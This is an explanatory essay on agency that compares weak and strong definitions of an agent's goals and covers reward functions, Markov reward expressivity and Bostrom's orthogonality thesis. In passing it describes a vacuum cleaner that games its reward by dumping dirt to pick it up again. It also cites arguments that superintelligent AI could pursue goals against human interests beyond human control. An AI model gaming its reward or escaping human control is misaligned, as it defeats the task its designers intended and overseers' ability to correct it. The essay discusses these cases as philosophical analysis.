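# Can an agent have any goal at all? Weak definitions of agency and the demand that goals be the agent's own

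## What is meant by an agent, a goal and an interest

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in them with some aim. People are the standard case, but researchers also apply the word to animals, single cells, robots and computer programs, and more controversially to companies and states. Most definitions require an agent to have at least one goal. They differ on whether any goal will do or whether the goal has to belong to the agent in some deeper way, for instance by being good for it.

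The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar by alternating between straight runs and tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* describes how receptors in its membrane detect changes in concentration over time, and how the cell tumbles less when the concentration of an attractant rises, which keeps it moving up the gradient. Nobody gave the bacterium the aim of reaching sugar, and the sugar feeds it.

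A thermostat also pursues an aim, since it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. But somebody else chose the temperature, and a warm room doesn't obviously benefit the thermostat.

*From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a delivery robot that carries food a couple of miles along city sidewalks using a single camera and a GPS receiver. An operator gives such a robot an address. The operator could just as easily give it a point in the harbour, and a simple enough robot would head there just as competently, driving off the pier on the way.

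If having a goal is enough to be an agent, all three are agents, and the robot is just as much an agent when it is heading to the harbour as when it is heading to the customer. Some people find that acceptable, but others think it shows that the definition leaves out whatever makes the bacterium different.

### Biehl's working definition

In a 2017 thesis, Martin Biehl tries to define an agent mathematically. He starts from a definition he takes to be common ground, that an agent is a "distinguished entity" that is part of a larger system and exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. The larger system is needed because an agent must have something outside itself to perceive and act on. On this reading, the three properties are all that distinguish an agent from other entities.

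Biehl calls this a very weak definition, and the reason matters for everything that follows. The definition contains no condition on how the goal relates to the entity that has it. The relation is arbitrary, so that, in his words, "any goals are valid for any agent". Swap the robot's destination from the customer's door to the harbour and it still perceives, still acts and still has a goal. (Biehl goes on to propose formal definitions of entities, of action and of perception. For goal-directedness he makes no proposal, and he calls what he ends up with proto-agents.)

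Biehl notes that stronger definitions require the goal to be somehow intrinsic to the agent. One requirement is that the goal be in the agent's own interest. A narrower requirement, which he gives as an example of the first, is that the goal secure the agent's survival or existence. A goal can easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a dying man who wants to hear his daughter play the piano has a goal that is good for him but does nothing to keep him alive. For the stronger view, Biehl cites, among others, the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who asks what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. He also cites Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), though their phrase "own agenda" also covers goals that somebody else designed in.

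A weak definition of agency requires a system to have some goal and puts no condition on how the goal relates to the system. A strong definition also requires the goal to be intrinsic to the agent.

### Goals, policies and reward functions

A goal is a condition that a system works to bring about or maintain, and the system's behaviour succeeds or fails depending on whether that condition is met. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) draws this distinction between a vehicle's destination, which the vehicle discards as a goal once it arrives, and a thermostat's temperature range, which the thermostat must go on maintaining.

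The part about success and failure separates a goal from a mere effect. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill has not succeeded at anything, whereas a thermostat that leaves the room freezing has failed. Philosophers call the existence of such a standard normativity. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas, whose view *The Foundations of Agency* examines, links normativity to aims through the principle that whatever aims at a goal thereby has that goal as a standard of success. Most of the difficulty is in saying what it takes to aim at something, which the principle does not explain.

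Some definitions require more. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve through its own action. The condition about action is sensible, since you can hope for a sunny day but can't make it your goal. The word "desires" is riskier, because it would rule out the thermostat, and perhaps the bacterium, without argument.

Engineers usually distinguish between what a system does and the goal it serves. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and so expresses a goal mathematically. If S is the set of possible situations and A the set of available actions, a simple policy is a function π: S → A and a simple reward function is u: S → ℝ. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024), which uses "utility function" and "reward function" interchangeably,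 describes a rational agent as one that tries to meet its goal by choosing actions that maximize or minimize u.

Nothing in this notation restricts u. If u is 1 when the robot is at the customer's door and 0 everywhere else, the best-scoring policy makes the delivery. If u is instead 1 only at a spot in the harbour, the best-scoring policy takes the robot off the pier. Both choices of u are equally valid mathematically, which restates Biehl's remark in symbols.

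In a real system, the goal can be a separate input. *GemNav* (2026) presents a robot navigation policy that receives the camera's view and a goal, which the operator can specify as an image, a position in two coordinates, or both. The policy predicts the next stretch of the robot's path from these inputs. If the operator specifies a different position, the same policy directs the robot somewhere else.

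A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because doing so helps it achieve another goal. A warehouse robot that stops work to find a charging station when its battery is low has acquired an instrumental goal, because charging lets it continue the work the warehouse bought it to do.

### Three things "any goal" can mean

"Any agent can have any goal" sounds like one claim, but it runs together at least three, and they need different evidence.

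One claim is about observers: an observer can ascribe any goal to any system. To ascribe a goal is to attribute it in order to explain or predict what the system does. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats goals and actions as two descriptions of the same thing. If you know an agent's goals completely, you can work out its best actions, ties aside, and if you know its actions, you can infer its goals. Somebody watching a thermostat can say that it aims to keep the room at 20 degrees, or that it aims to burn gas on cold days. But some ascriptions predict better than others, and anyone who thinks the thermostat is aiming at 30 degrees will predict its behaviour wrongly. So the claim is true in the sense that nothing stops an observer from ascribing any goal. It is harder to say how far a system's behaviour narrows down which goal to ascribe.

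The claim that an agent can have any goal can also mean that a designer, a user or a training process can install any goal in a system. This engineering claim holds only within limits. GemNav accepts only goals that an image or a position can express, so nobody can use it to write a sonnet. Its output also includes a signal that the goal is unreachable, which works as a refusal to plan. The sidewalk robot's designers deliberately weakened the goal's influence. Its policy uses goal information to rank and select among candidate actions, which is meant to stop the robot from simply taking the shortest path regardless of the scene. If none of the candidates led over the edge, the robot might just get stuck at the railing when given a destination in the harbour. The robot that drives off the pier is therefore a simplification, but I don't think this matters much, since somebody could build one.

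The third claim is that any goal can be the system's own, meaning that it belongs to the system by some further standard, such as the system's self-maintenance, learning history or capacity to reflect. Strong definitions of agency deny this claim, which could be false even if the other two were true. For example, a conscript ordered to hold a bridge has an installed goal, and onlookers correctly ascribe it to him, but he may not care about the bridge.

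An installed goal may still be the system's own. At least for people, where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl (2014) gives the case of a parent who strongly shapes a child's choice of career. You might have to cite the parent's intentions to explain what the child wants, but a promotion in that career still benefits the child.

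This is why the two camps often fail to address each other's claims. An engineer can show that a robot will accept any coordinates without showing that arriving there would be the robot's own goal. Similarly, if a biologist traces the bacterium's swimming to its need for food, that does not rule out engineering a bacterium to swim towards something useless.

### Two senses of interest

Strong definitions rely heavily on the word "interest", which is hard to define. *Understanding “interests”* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2025) summarizes the account of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a person's interests as all the things "in which one has a stake". He divided them into welfare interests, the basics that anyone needs to function, and ulterior interests, a person's higher aspirations.

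The dispute about agency needs a different distinction, between welfare interests and derived interests. A system's welfare interest is what is good or bad for the system itself, whether or not it pursues it. (Feinberg uses the phrase more narrowly, for basic needs only.) A derived interest is whatever would help the system reach the goals it already has. A smoker who has no wish to stop still has a welfare interest in stopping. Her derived interests include having a working lighter and a shop that stays open late.

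Now go back to the requirement that an agent's goals be in its own interest, and suppose that "interest" means only derived interest. Say that an event is in a system's derived interest, relative to a goal G, if it makes G more likely:

P(G | event) > P(G | no event)

If the event is G itself, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 0, so reaching G is in the system's interest for every G that is neither certain nor impossible. If the robot's goal is the harbour, a charged battery, an open gate and a missing railing are all in its interest, and so is hitting the water. The requirement therefore excludes nothing, and the strong definition reduces to the weak one.

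The requirement might still have some content as a demand for coherence, because a system with several goals could fail the test if one of them got in the way of the others. That demand constrains how goals fit together but leaves open what they are, so a robot with the harbour as its only goal would meet it.

The other rescue appeals to survival. Nearly any goal is easier to reach if you still exist, so a system with nearly any goal has a derived interest in surviving. *What is an intelligent system?* describes the warehouse robot's trip to the charger both as securing the robot's "own survival" and as letting it get on with its main tasks. But survival here is instrumental, so it matters only while it helps the robot reach its goal. The robot bound for the harbour has a derived interest in staying intact only until it reaches the end of the pier.

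So a strong definition needs welfare interests and a way to say what they are without starting from the goals the system happens to have. The bacterium looks like the most promising place to find one. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* summarizes experiments that the biochemist Julius Adler published in 1969 on what attracts these cells. Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolize extensively fail to attract them, and some that they cannot metabolize do attract them. A cell that climbs a gradient of a chemical it cannot use is succeeding at climbing but doing badly at feeding.

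Bacteria usually pursue what nourishes them. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reviews several studies in which the strongest attractants within a chemical class are also the compounds that bacteria prefer to consume, and *Bacterial Chemotaxis* points to species in which metabolism influences where the cell swims. Still, a few exceptions are enough to show that what a bacterium pursues and what nourishes it are different things.

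It is much less clear whether they show that the bacterium has a welfare. A defender of the weak definition can answer that the observer has picked out two goals, climbing and feeding, and labelled one of them "welfare". Anyone who rejects that answer has to explain why feeding, rather than climbing, counts as the cell's good.

Basl discusses one such explanation. Organisms have parts and processes organized towards ends such as survival and reproduction, and natural selection determines those ends. For example, the heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured it for doing so. Whatever promotes an organism's ends is then in its interest, whether or not it has a mind. Basl calls these interests "teleo interests", and they depend on something other than what the organism is currently pursuing.

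The same reasoning extends to machines. A designer's intentions can give a thing ends just as selection can, and Basl argues that if mindless organisms have teleo interests, then mindless machines have them too. This helps a little with the pier case, since driving into the sea would plausibly be bad for a robot built to deliver food. But if the designer had built the same robot to drive off piers, this reasoning implies that driving into the sea would be good for it. The designer would then supply both the goal and the matching interest, and the strong definition would again be at risk of excluding nothing.

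Basl also reports that some philosophers doubt that teleo interests have anything to do with welfare. On their view, to call water good for a tree is only to say that it serves one of the tree's ends. If they are right, a teleo interest is a derived interest with a longer history. Other philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have a welfare. If so, and if an agent's goals must serve its welfare, then the bacterium, the thermostat and the robot are all not agents. Most biologists who favour strong definitions would not accept that result for the bacterium.

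## Definitions that leave the goal open

A weak definition of agency avoids these problems about welfare because none of its conditions depend on welfare. The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and writes to a screen.

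This definition doesn't include a goal. Russell and Norvig introduce goals only when they ask what makes one agent better than another. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A short table describes one way for it to behave: on a dirty square, suck; on a clean A, go right; on a clean B, go left. Judging whether these entries are right requires a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. A rational agent picks the action it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived and what it knew at the start.

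Usually a designer chooses the performance measure, and the same agent can be rational under one measure and do badly under another. Suppose clean squares stay clean and the cleaner earns one point per clean square at each step. Then it acts rationally by following its table. If it also loses a point for every move, it does badly, because it keeps moving between two squares that are already clean.

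Russell and Norvig offer advice on choosing a measure. It should score the environment, not the agent's opinion of its own performance, since an agent could then get a perfect score by deluding itself. It should also reward what the designer actually wants. A cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. This advice helps a designer who wants a clean floor, but the cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt is still rational by their definition. For an automated taxi, they list wear and tear among the things to minimize, along with fuel and journey time, so the designer decides how much the taxi's own condition counts.

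They also think that a rational agent should be autonomous, meaning that it should rely more on what it perceives and less on what its designer knew in advance. This places no condition on the agent's goals, although the word "autonomous" suggests one. A cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear becomes more autonomous, but it still maximizes a measure that somebody else wrote.

The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings included goals in their 1995 definition of a "weak notion of agency", which covers any computer system with four properties. The system is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It also communicates with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The definition doesn't limit which goals these are. Nor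 does autonomy in this sense require the system to choose its own goals, so a program that books whatever flights its user asks for can be autonomous.

Wooldridge and Jennings also have a "strong notion", but it leaves the choice of goal just as open. As Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, explains it, the strong notion requires an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions, and requires the program to represent them explicitly. A programmer could meet that requirement by writing "desire: be in the harbour" into the sidewalk robot's code. It concerns how a system stores its goals, and says nothing about whether they are the system's own. (Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno go further, reserving the word "autonomous" for agents that generate goals from their own motivations.)

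### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, set a permissive standard for saying that a machine believes or wants something. Saying this is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it.

McCarthy thought that, for practical reasons, we may need beliefs and goals to explain a program even when we have its complete code. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. Talk of beliefs and goals can also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.

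His simplest example is a thermostat. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs this to understand a thermostat and that he is partly being provocative. But he also describes a time when his own heating made it too hot upstairs. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither was true, as a controller couldn't shut off the hot water because a valve was stuck, but the talk of beliefs had given him two definite things to check.

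McCarthy treats a goal as part of an explanation, so the goals we can ascribe to a machine are limited by how good the explanation is. He lists criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should be as consistent as possible, contain the obvious consequences of its members and change in a reasonable way over time. Goals appear in it as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine should by and large do what it believes will achieve them. This rules out ascribing the goal of a freezing room to an ordinary thermostat, because it turns on the heat when the room gets cold. McCarthy also prefers to ascribe no more beliefs than necessary, so he ascribes none to stones, which neither change nor behave. None of the criteria requires that reaching the goal benefit the machine.

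(McCarthy expected that two equally good ascriptions would rarely differ radically, much as two different solutions to a long cryptogram almost never both make sense. Whether behaviour really pins down a goal that well is a separate dispute.)

Lind uses McCarthy's paper to support a looser definition, which he calls the "very weak notion of agency". On this notion, a software designer decides which parts of the software are agents, whatever their properties or internal workings. Lind reads McCarthy as placing no constraints on what we may ascribe mental qualities to, and concludes that anything can be an agent. This is a misreading, since McCarthy thought such ascriptions were correct only sometimes, and only if made conservatively. Lind's practical argument is better. He found it annoying when designers disagreed over whether a component was an agent, and his notion lets them get on with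 the work. The drawback is that only the designer's convenience limits which goals a component has.

### The reward function as a free term

The mathematics of sequential decisions makes the separation between agent and goal explicit. A Markov decision process has six parts:

- a set S of states, which are the situations that can arise
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
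- a starting state s₀
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function R

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, where a reward received t steps after the first is multiplied by γᵗ.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) writes such a process as a pair (E, R), where E is everything except the reward. R is therefore a free term, as u was for the delivery robot, and you can replace it without changing E.

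For example, put a robot in the middle of a corridor of five cells. It can step left or right. It receives a reward of 1 on arriving at the right end, where the task stops, and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9. In a world without chance, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. (Once the task has stopped, nothing more is added.) You can solve this by working backwards from the end. In the cell next to the right end, stepping right is worth 1. So in the middle cell, stepping right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One cell further left, the best action is worth 0.81, so stepping left from the middle is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The robot should go right.

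If we move the reward to the left end, the same calculation gives 0.9 for stepping left and 0.729 for stepping right, so the robot should go left.

Now let the reward be 1 for running the battery flat. The state has to include the robot's charge as well as its position. Suppose the battery holds two units and starts full, each step uses one unit, and a charger in the cell just right of the middle refills the battery. If the robot steps left, the battery can be flat after two steps, so stepping left is worth 0.9. If it steps right, the charger refills the battery and the robot needs two more steps to drain it. Stepping right is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the best plan is to avoid the charger.

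The planning method is the same in all three cases, and no term in it refers to what keeps the robot running. The robot's battery charge affects the plan only if the reward depends on it or the robot needs it to reach the reward.

In the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, the goal belongs to the environment. An agent π receives both observations and rewards from an environment μ, and its intelligence is

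Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The sum includes all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed bound, and it gives simpler environments more weight. An agent scores well by obtaining whatever each environment rewards. An environment that rewards recharging gets more weight than one that rewards a flat battery only if its shortest program is shorter. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, also depends on separating ability from goals.

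A third arrangement makes the goal an input. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe one example of a policy as a neural network that outputs actions given goals and past observations. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned policy. GemNav, the navigation system that accepts an image or a position as its goal, is one. In the corridor, if g is the number of the target cell, the agent can follow a single rule and step right when g is greater than its own cell's number and left when g is smaller. This policy works for five different goals, but nobody can give it the goal of a flat battery, because g can only be the number of a cell.

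### What "any goal" ranges over

Similarly, if a definition leaves the reward function open, "any goal" means any goal that some reward function can express. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, assume that this includes every goal. Their "reward hypothesis" is that maximizing expected total reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

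Abel and colleagues tested this assumption mathematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward function Alice writes. Alice's task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In the standard version of the first case, a reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy scores strictly less. For all three kinds of task, they prove that there are cases that no Markov reward function captures. (A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.)

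The central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. For instance, a watchman walks back and forth between two rooms and has to whistle in exactly one of them, but it doesn't matter which. Two of his four policies are acceptable, whistling only in the first room and whistling only in the second. Whistling in both rooms or in neither is not.

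The proof is short if we assume that he always moves to the other room after acting. Let r₁(a) be the reward for action a in the first room and r₂(b) the reward for action b in the second. Starting in the first room, he collects r₁(a) at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and r₂(b) at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The value of his policy is therefore

V(a, b) = [r₁(a) + γ r₂(b)] / (1 − γ²)

The contributions of the two rooms simply add up. Writing W for whistling and N for not whistling, it follows that

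V(W, N) + V(N, W) = V(W, W) + V(N, N)

If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V*, the left side is 2V*. Neither term on the right can be greater than V*, so both must equal V*, and the two unacceptable policies are also optimal. Therefore, no reward function makes exactly the acceptable pair optimal. A reward function cannot even make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be greater than the right.

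Abel and colleagues report that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help with this task. They also found such cases in random examples, not just specially built ones. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward functions could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

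I think this only slightly weakens the claim that any goal is valid for any agent, because a reward function can pick out any single course of behaviour. If the reward is 1 for each action a chosen policy prescribes and 0 for every other action, no policy can do better than the chosen one, and any policy that departs from it in a situation that actually comes up will do worse. Policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches will always tie, a case that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. The watchman's task causes trouble because it allows either of two policies but excludes their mixtures.

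The limit also depends on how we write the goal down. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that the result concerns rewards that are Markov with respect to the same states as the environment. If we let the state record what the watchman did in the last room, we can reward him for doing the opposite in the next one. Rewards made up of several numbers can express even more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (policies that involve no chance), some such reward characterizes it.

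There are other preferences that no single number can represent. *Aligned with Whom?* gives the example of lexicographic preferences, where one consideration takes absolute priority and another only breaks ties. Someone who would never trade any safety for any amount of speed has such preferences, and no single number can represent them if safety and speed both vary continuously.

None of this supports the strong definition, because the excluded goals are not the ones that are bad for the agent. No reward function on the original two states can express the goal of whistling in exactly one room, though this would do the watchman no harm. A one-line reward function can express the goal of running the battery flat, even though this shuts the robot down.

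### Reasons to stay weak

The most obvious reason to leave the goal open is generality. *Aligned with Whom?* counts anything that interacts with its environment as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which takes in people, companies, governments and AI systems. The paper also notes that simple models in the social sciences take an agent's goals as given from outside and then work out what the agent will do. An economist can predict how a tax will affect cigarette sales without deciding whether smoking is good for smokers. (Such models can oversimplify people, who have to balance competing goals, but requiring the goals to be good for them wouldn't fix that.)

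A weak definition also lets researchers start work before anyone has settled what life or welfare is. For example, a roboticist can test whether a delivery robot reaches the right address without deciding whether mindless things can have welfare.

Engineers often need the goal to be able to vary independently of the system. McCarthy noted that the goals we ascribe to a program are likely to be close to those its designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find. If the vacuum cleaner's behaviour makes sense only as an attempt to pick up as much dirt as possible, including dirt it has just dumped, the designer knows what to fix. A definition that didn't count the unwanted goal as a goal would make the fault harder to diagnose.

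Bengio and colleagues have a similar reason for leaving the goal open, though they are writing about far more capable systems. They argue that AI agents could become dangerous by pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, and this danger doesn't depend on whether the goals are good for the AI. They say agency comes in degrees and has three components: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence and its goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. This "requires an (arbitrary) choice of what to value", between a goal and its negation. By this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and one that preferred losing would be just as goal-directed.

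"Arbitrary" here means that being goal-directed doesn't settle which way the preference goes, so something else has to, such as a designer or a training process. The choice needn't be random. A company that trains a chess program to win, for example, has good reasons for doing so.

Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes some systems. They deny that a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, is goal-directed if its training only teaches it to match the probabilities in its data. If the training artificially gives one category twice the weight, they say the classifier has a preference. They use this distinction to propose an AI system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. I'm not sure the distinction is as sharp as they suggest, since even the ordinary classifier can succeed or fail at classifying. But it does show that a definition can be fairly specific about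 what having a goal involves without limiting which goals an agent may have.

### Thermostats as agents

Definitions this general count thermostats as agents. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, lists them alongside humans, robots and software. McCarthy was willing to accept this. Russell and Norvig soften the result by calling the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. They say you could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when somebody enters "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help you understand the calculator.

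Usefulness gives a sensible reason to talk about goals in some cases and not in others, but it makes agency depend partly on who is describing the system and why. *Aligned with Whom?* accepts this and calls its own definition "shallow". Under that definition, a robot may be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when somebody recycles it for scrap. There is also no threshold at which a simple mechanism becomes an agent. As engineers improve the mechanism, describing it by its goals gradually becomes more efficient.

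Defining a goal by whether "it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal" works for predicting a robot, but is less helpful for explaining what a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks, because the description can be true of both. McCarthy imagines a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, and says that we should still credit it with knowing whether the room is too cold, because this might help us fix it. The description is then useful because of a goal that the people in the house have, which is to get the thermostat fixed.

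## The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would be a possible agent. A thermostat will hold a room at whatever temperature you choose, and the thesis implies that a very intelligent agent could have an equally arbitrary goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

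Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A sand-counting machine is intelligent in this sense if it finds good ways to count sand, whether or not the counting is worth doing.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how narrow this sense is. A man cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, because the man could still be excellent at planning, such as finding a cheap surgeon who only operates on Tuesdays.

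The idea that reasoning and wanting are separate is much older than AI. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that we use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that our wants come from the passions. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Bostrom uses a modern version of this view, which holds that beliefs, even beliefs about what would be good to do, never move anyone to act without some desire.

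This helps defend the orthogonality thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good and therefore want it. If Hume is right, the discovery alone wouldn't make the machine want what is good. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. A machine might have a desire so strong that it overrides whatever its beliefs would otherwise make it do. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming the relevant beliefs, or work so differently from us that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

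### From a definition to a machine

A weak definition of agency doesn't establish the orthogonality thesis, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to allow any goal.

Under a weak definition, the sand-counting machine is an agent if it perceives, acts and pursues the goal of counting sand. The definition doesn't settle whether such a machine could exist. Similarly, defining a bridge as a structure that carries a road over an obstacle sets no limit on its length, but it doesn't follow that a single span could cross the Atlantic.

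The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, for nearly any final goal G, a highly capable system with G could exist. Deriving this from the definition requires the further premise that some arrangement of parts would predict and plan well and use that ability to pursue G. The robot in the corridor supports this premise in a very small world, since the same planning method took it to either end or to a flat battery, depending on the reward. But the corridor had only five cells, and the thesis is meant to cover systems far more capable than people.

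It takes still more to show that anyone is likely to build such a system, since that depends on who builds it, how and why. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every domain) an arbitrary goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who warn about AI replace this modest claim with a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair against anyone who treats the thesis alone as evidence about probability. Bostrom also thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate judgement about engineering that could be wrong even if the thesis is right.

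Strong definitions of agency don't refute the thesis either. If only systems whose goals serve their own welfare count as agents, a paperclip-making machine might not be an agent, but it could still make paperclips with superhuman skill. Bostrom could restate his thesis in terms of "optimization processes", a more neutral term he mentions himself, without losing anything he cares about.

### Armstrong's argument from construction

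In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to supply the premise about construction. He says that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. His test for having a goal is about as weak as McCarthy's. If an agent ends up making ice cream even when it starts from very different positions, he counts ice cream among its goals.

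Armstrong starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximizer, which works with any reward signal. No computer can run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run need impractical amounts of computing power. So Armstrong imagines asking something like AIXI to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If the designer can succeed, then such a machine can exist, even though the designer can't.

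This argument is less convincing than it looks, because somebody who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G will also think that the perfect designer would fail. But it does show how much that person has to believe. Armstrong points out that they must think a human society would fail to build an efficient machine with goal G even if it were desperate to build one and had a million years and enormous resources. That is hard to believe if G is making paperclips.

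His argument from Oracles is better. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Connect one to a system of roughly human intelligence that has goal G. The second system asks what would happen if it took each of the actions open to it, and then takes the action a with the highest value of

P(G | a)

Together, the Oracle and the second system pursue G with superhuman skill. Replacing G with another goal changes which answers the second system acts on, but the Oracle stays the same. So anyone who thinks a superintelligent agent couldn't pursue G must claim either that nobody could build an Oracle or that its predictions would be useless to a system that pursues G.

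An opponent could accept the first option and argue that nothing can predict that well without caring about some things more than others. Armstrong himself says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false. Convergence means that every superintelligence we could build ends up with one of a few goals, and incompleteness means that there are large categories of goals none of them could have. Armstrong argues mainly against convergence and admits that incompleteness is more plausible, so his arguments support "a very wide range of goals" better than they support "any goal".

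### Goals that might be exceptions

Some goals are too complicated for a given system to hold. A memory of n bits can be in only 2ⁿ states, so a system with 10 bits can distinguish at most 1,024 goals. Bostrom mentions this limit for very simple systems, and Armstrong extends it to clever ones. If it takes five planets' worth of material to write a goal down, or twenty years to check what the goal is, no agent can pursue it intelligently. These limits depend on a goal's length, not on whether the goal is good for the agent, so almost any system could hold a goal as short as "run the battery flat".

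Other goals interfere with intelligence. Bostrom notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong doubts that it would have become intelligent at all. Armstrong also gives an example based on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He imagines an agent that wants to prove the statement that the more intelligent being it could become would be unable to prove. If the agent became more intelligent, it would have a different statement to prove.

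The goal of destroying oneself doesn't belong in the same group, because it limits how long an agent lasts but not how intelligent it can be in the meantime. A guided missile steers itself competently until it explodes, and a much more intelligent missile could do the same. If an agent's only goal is to sink itself in the deepest part of the Pacific in twenty years' time, intelligence is useful to it until then.

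Armstrong reads the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, and he sets aside how they develop or what becomes of them. On this reading, the thesis also covers agents that aim to destroy themselves. But it then leaves open whether things that last a long time need goals that help them last.

### Whether a clever system would drop a silly goal

People sometimes think about what they want and conclude that they should want something else. If this is part of being intelligent, a sufficiently intelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips might decide that they aren't worth making.

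Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point against the best-known application of the thesis, the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They state the argument's two premises as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control needs general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. The premise about goals needs instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without ever questioning it. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

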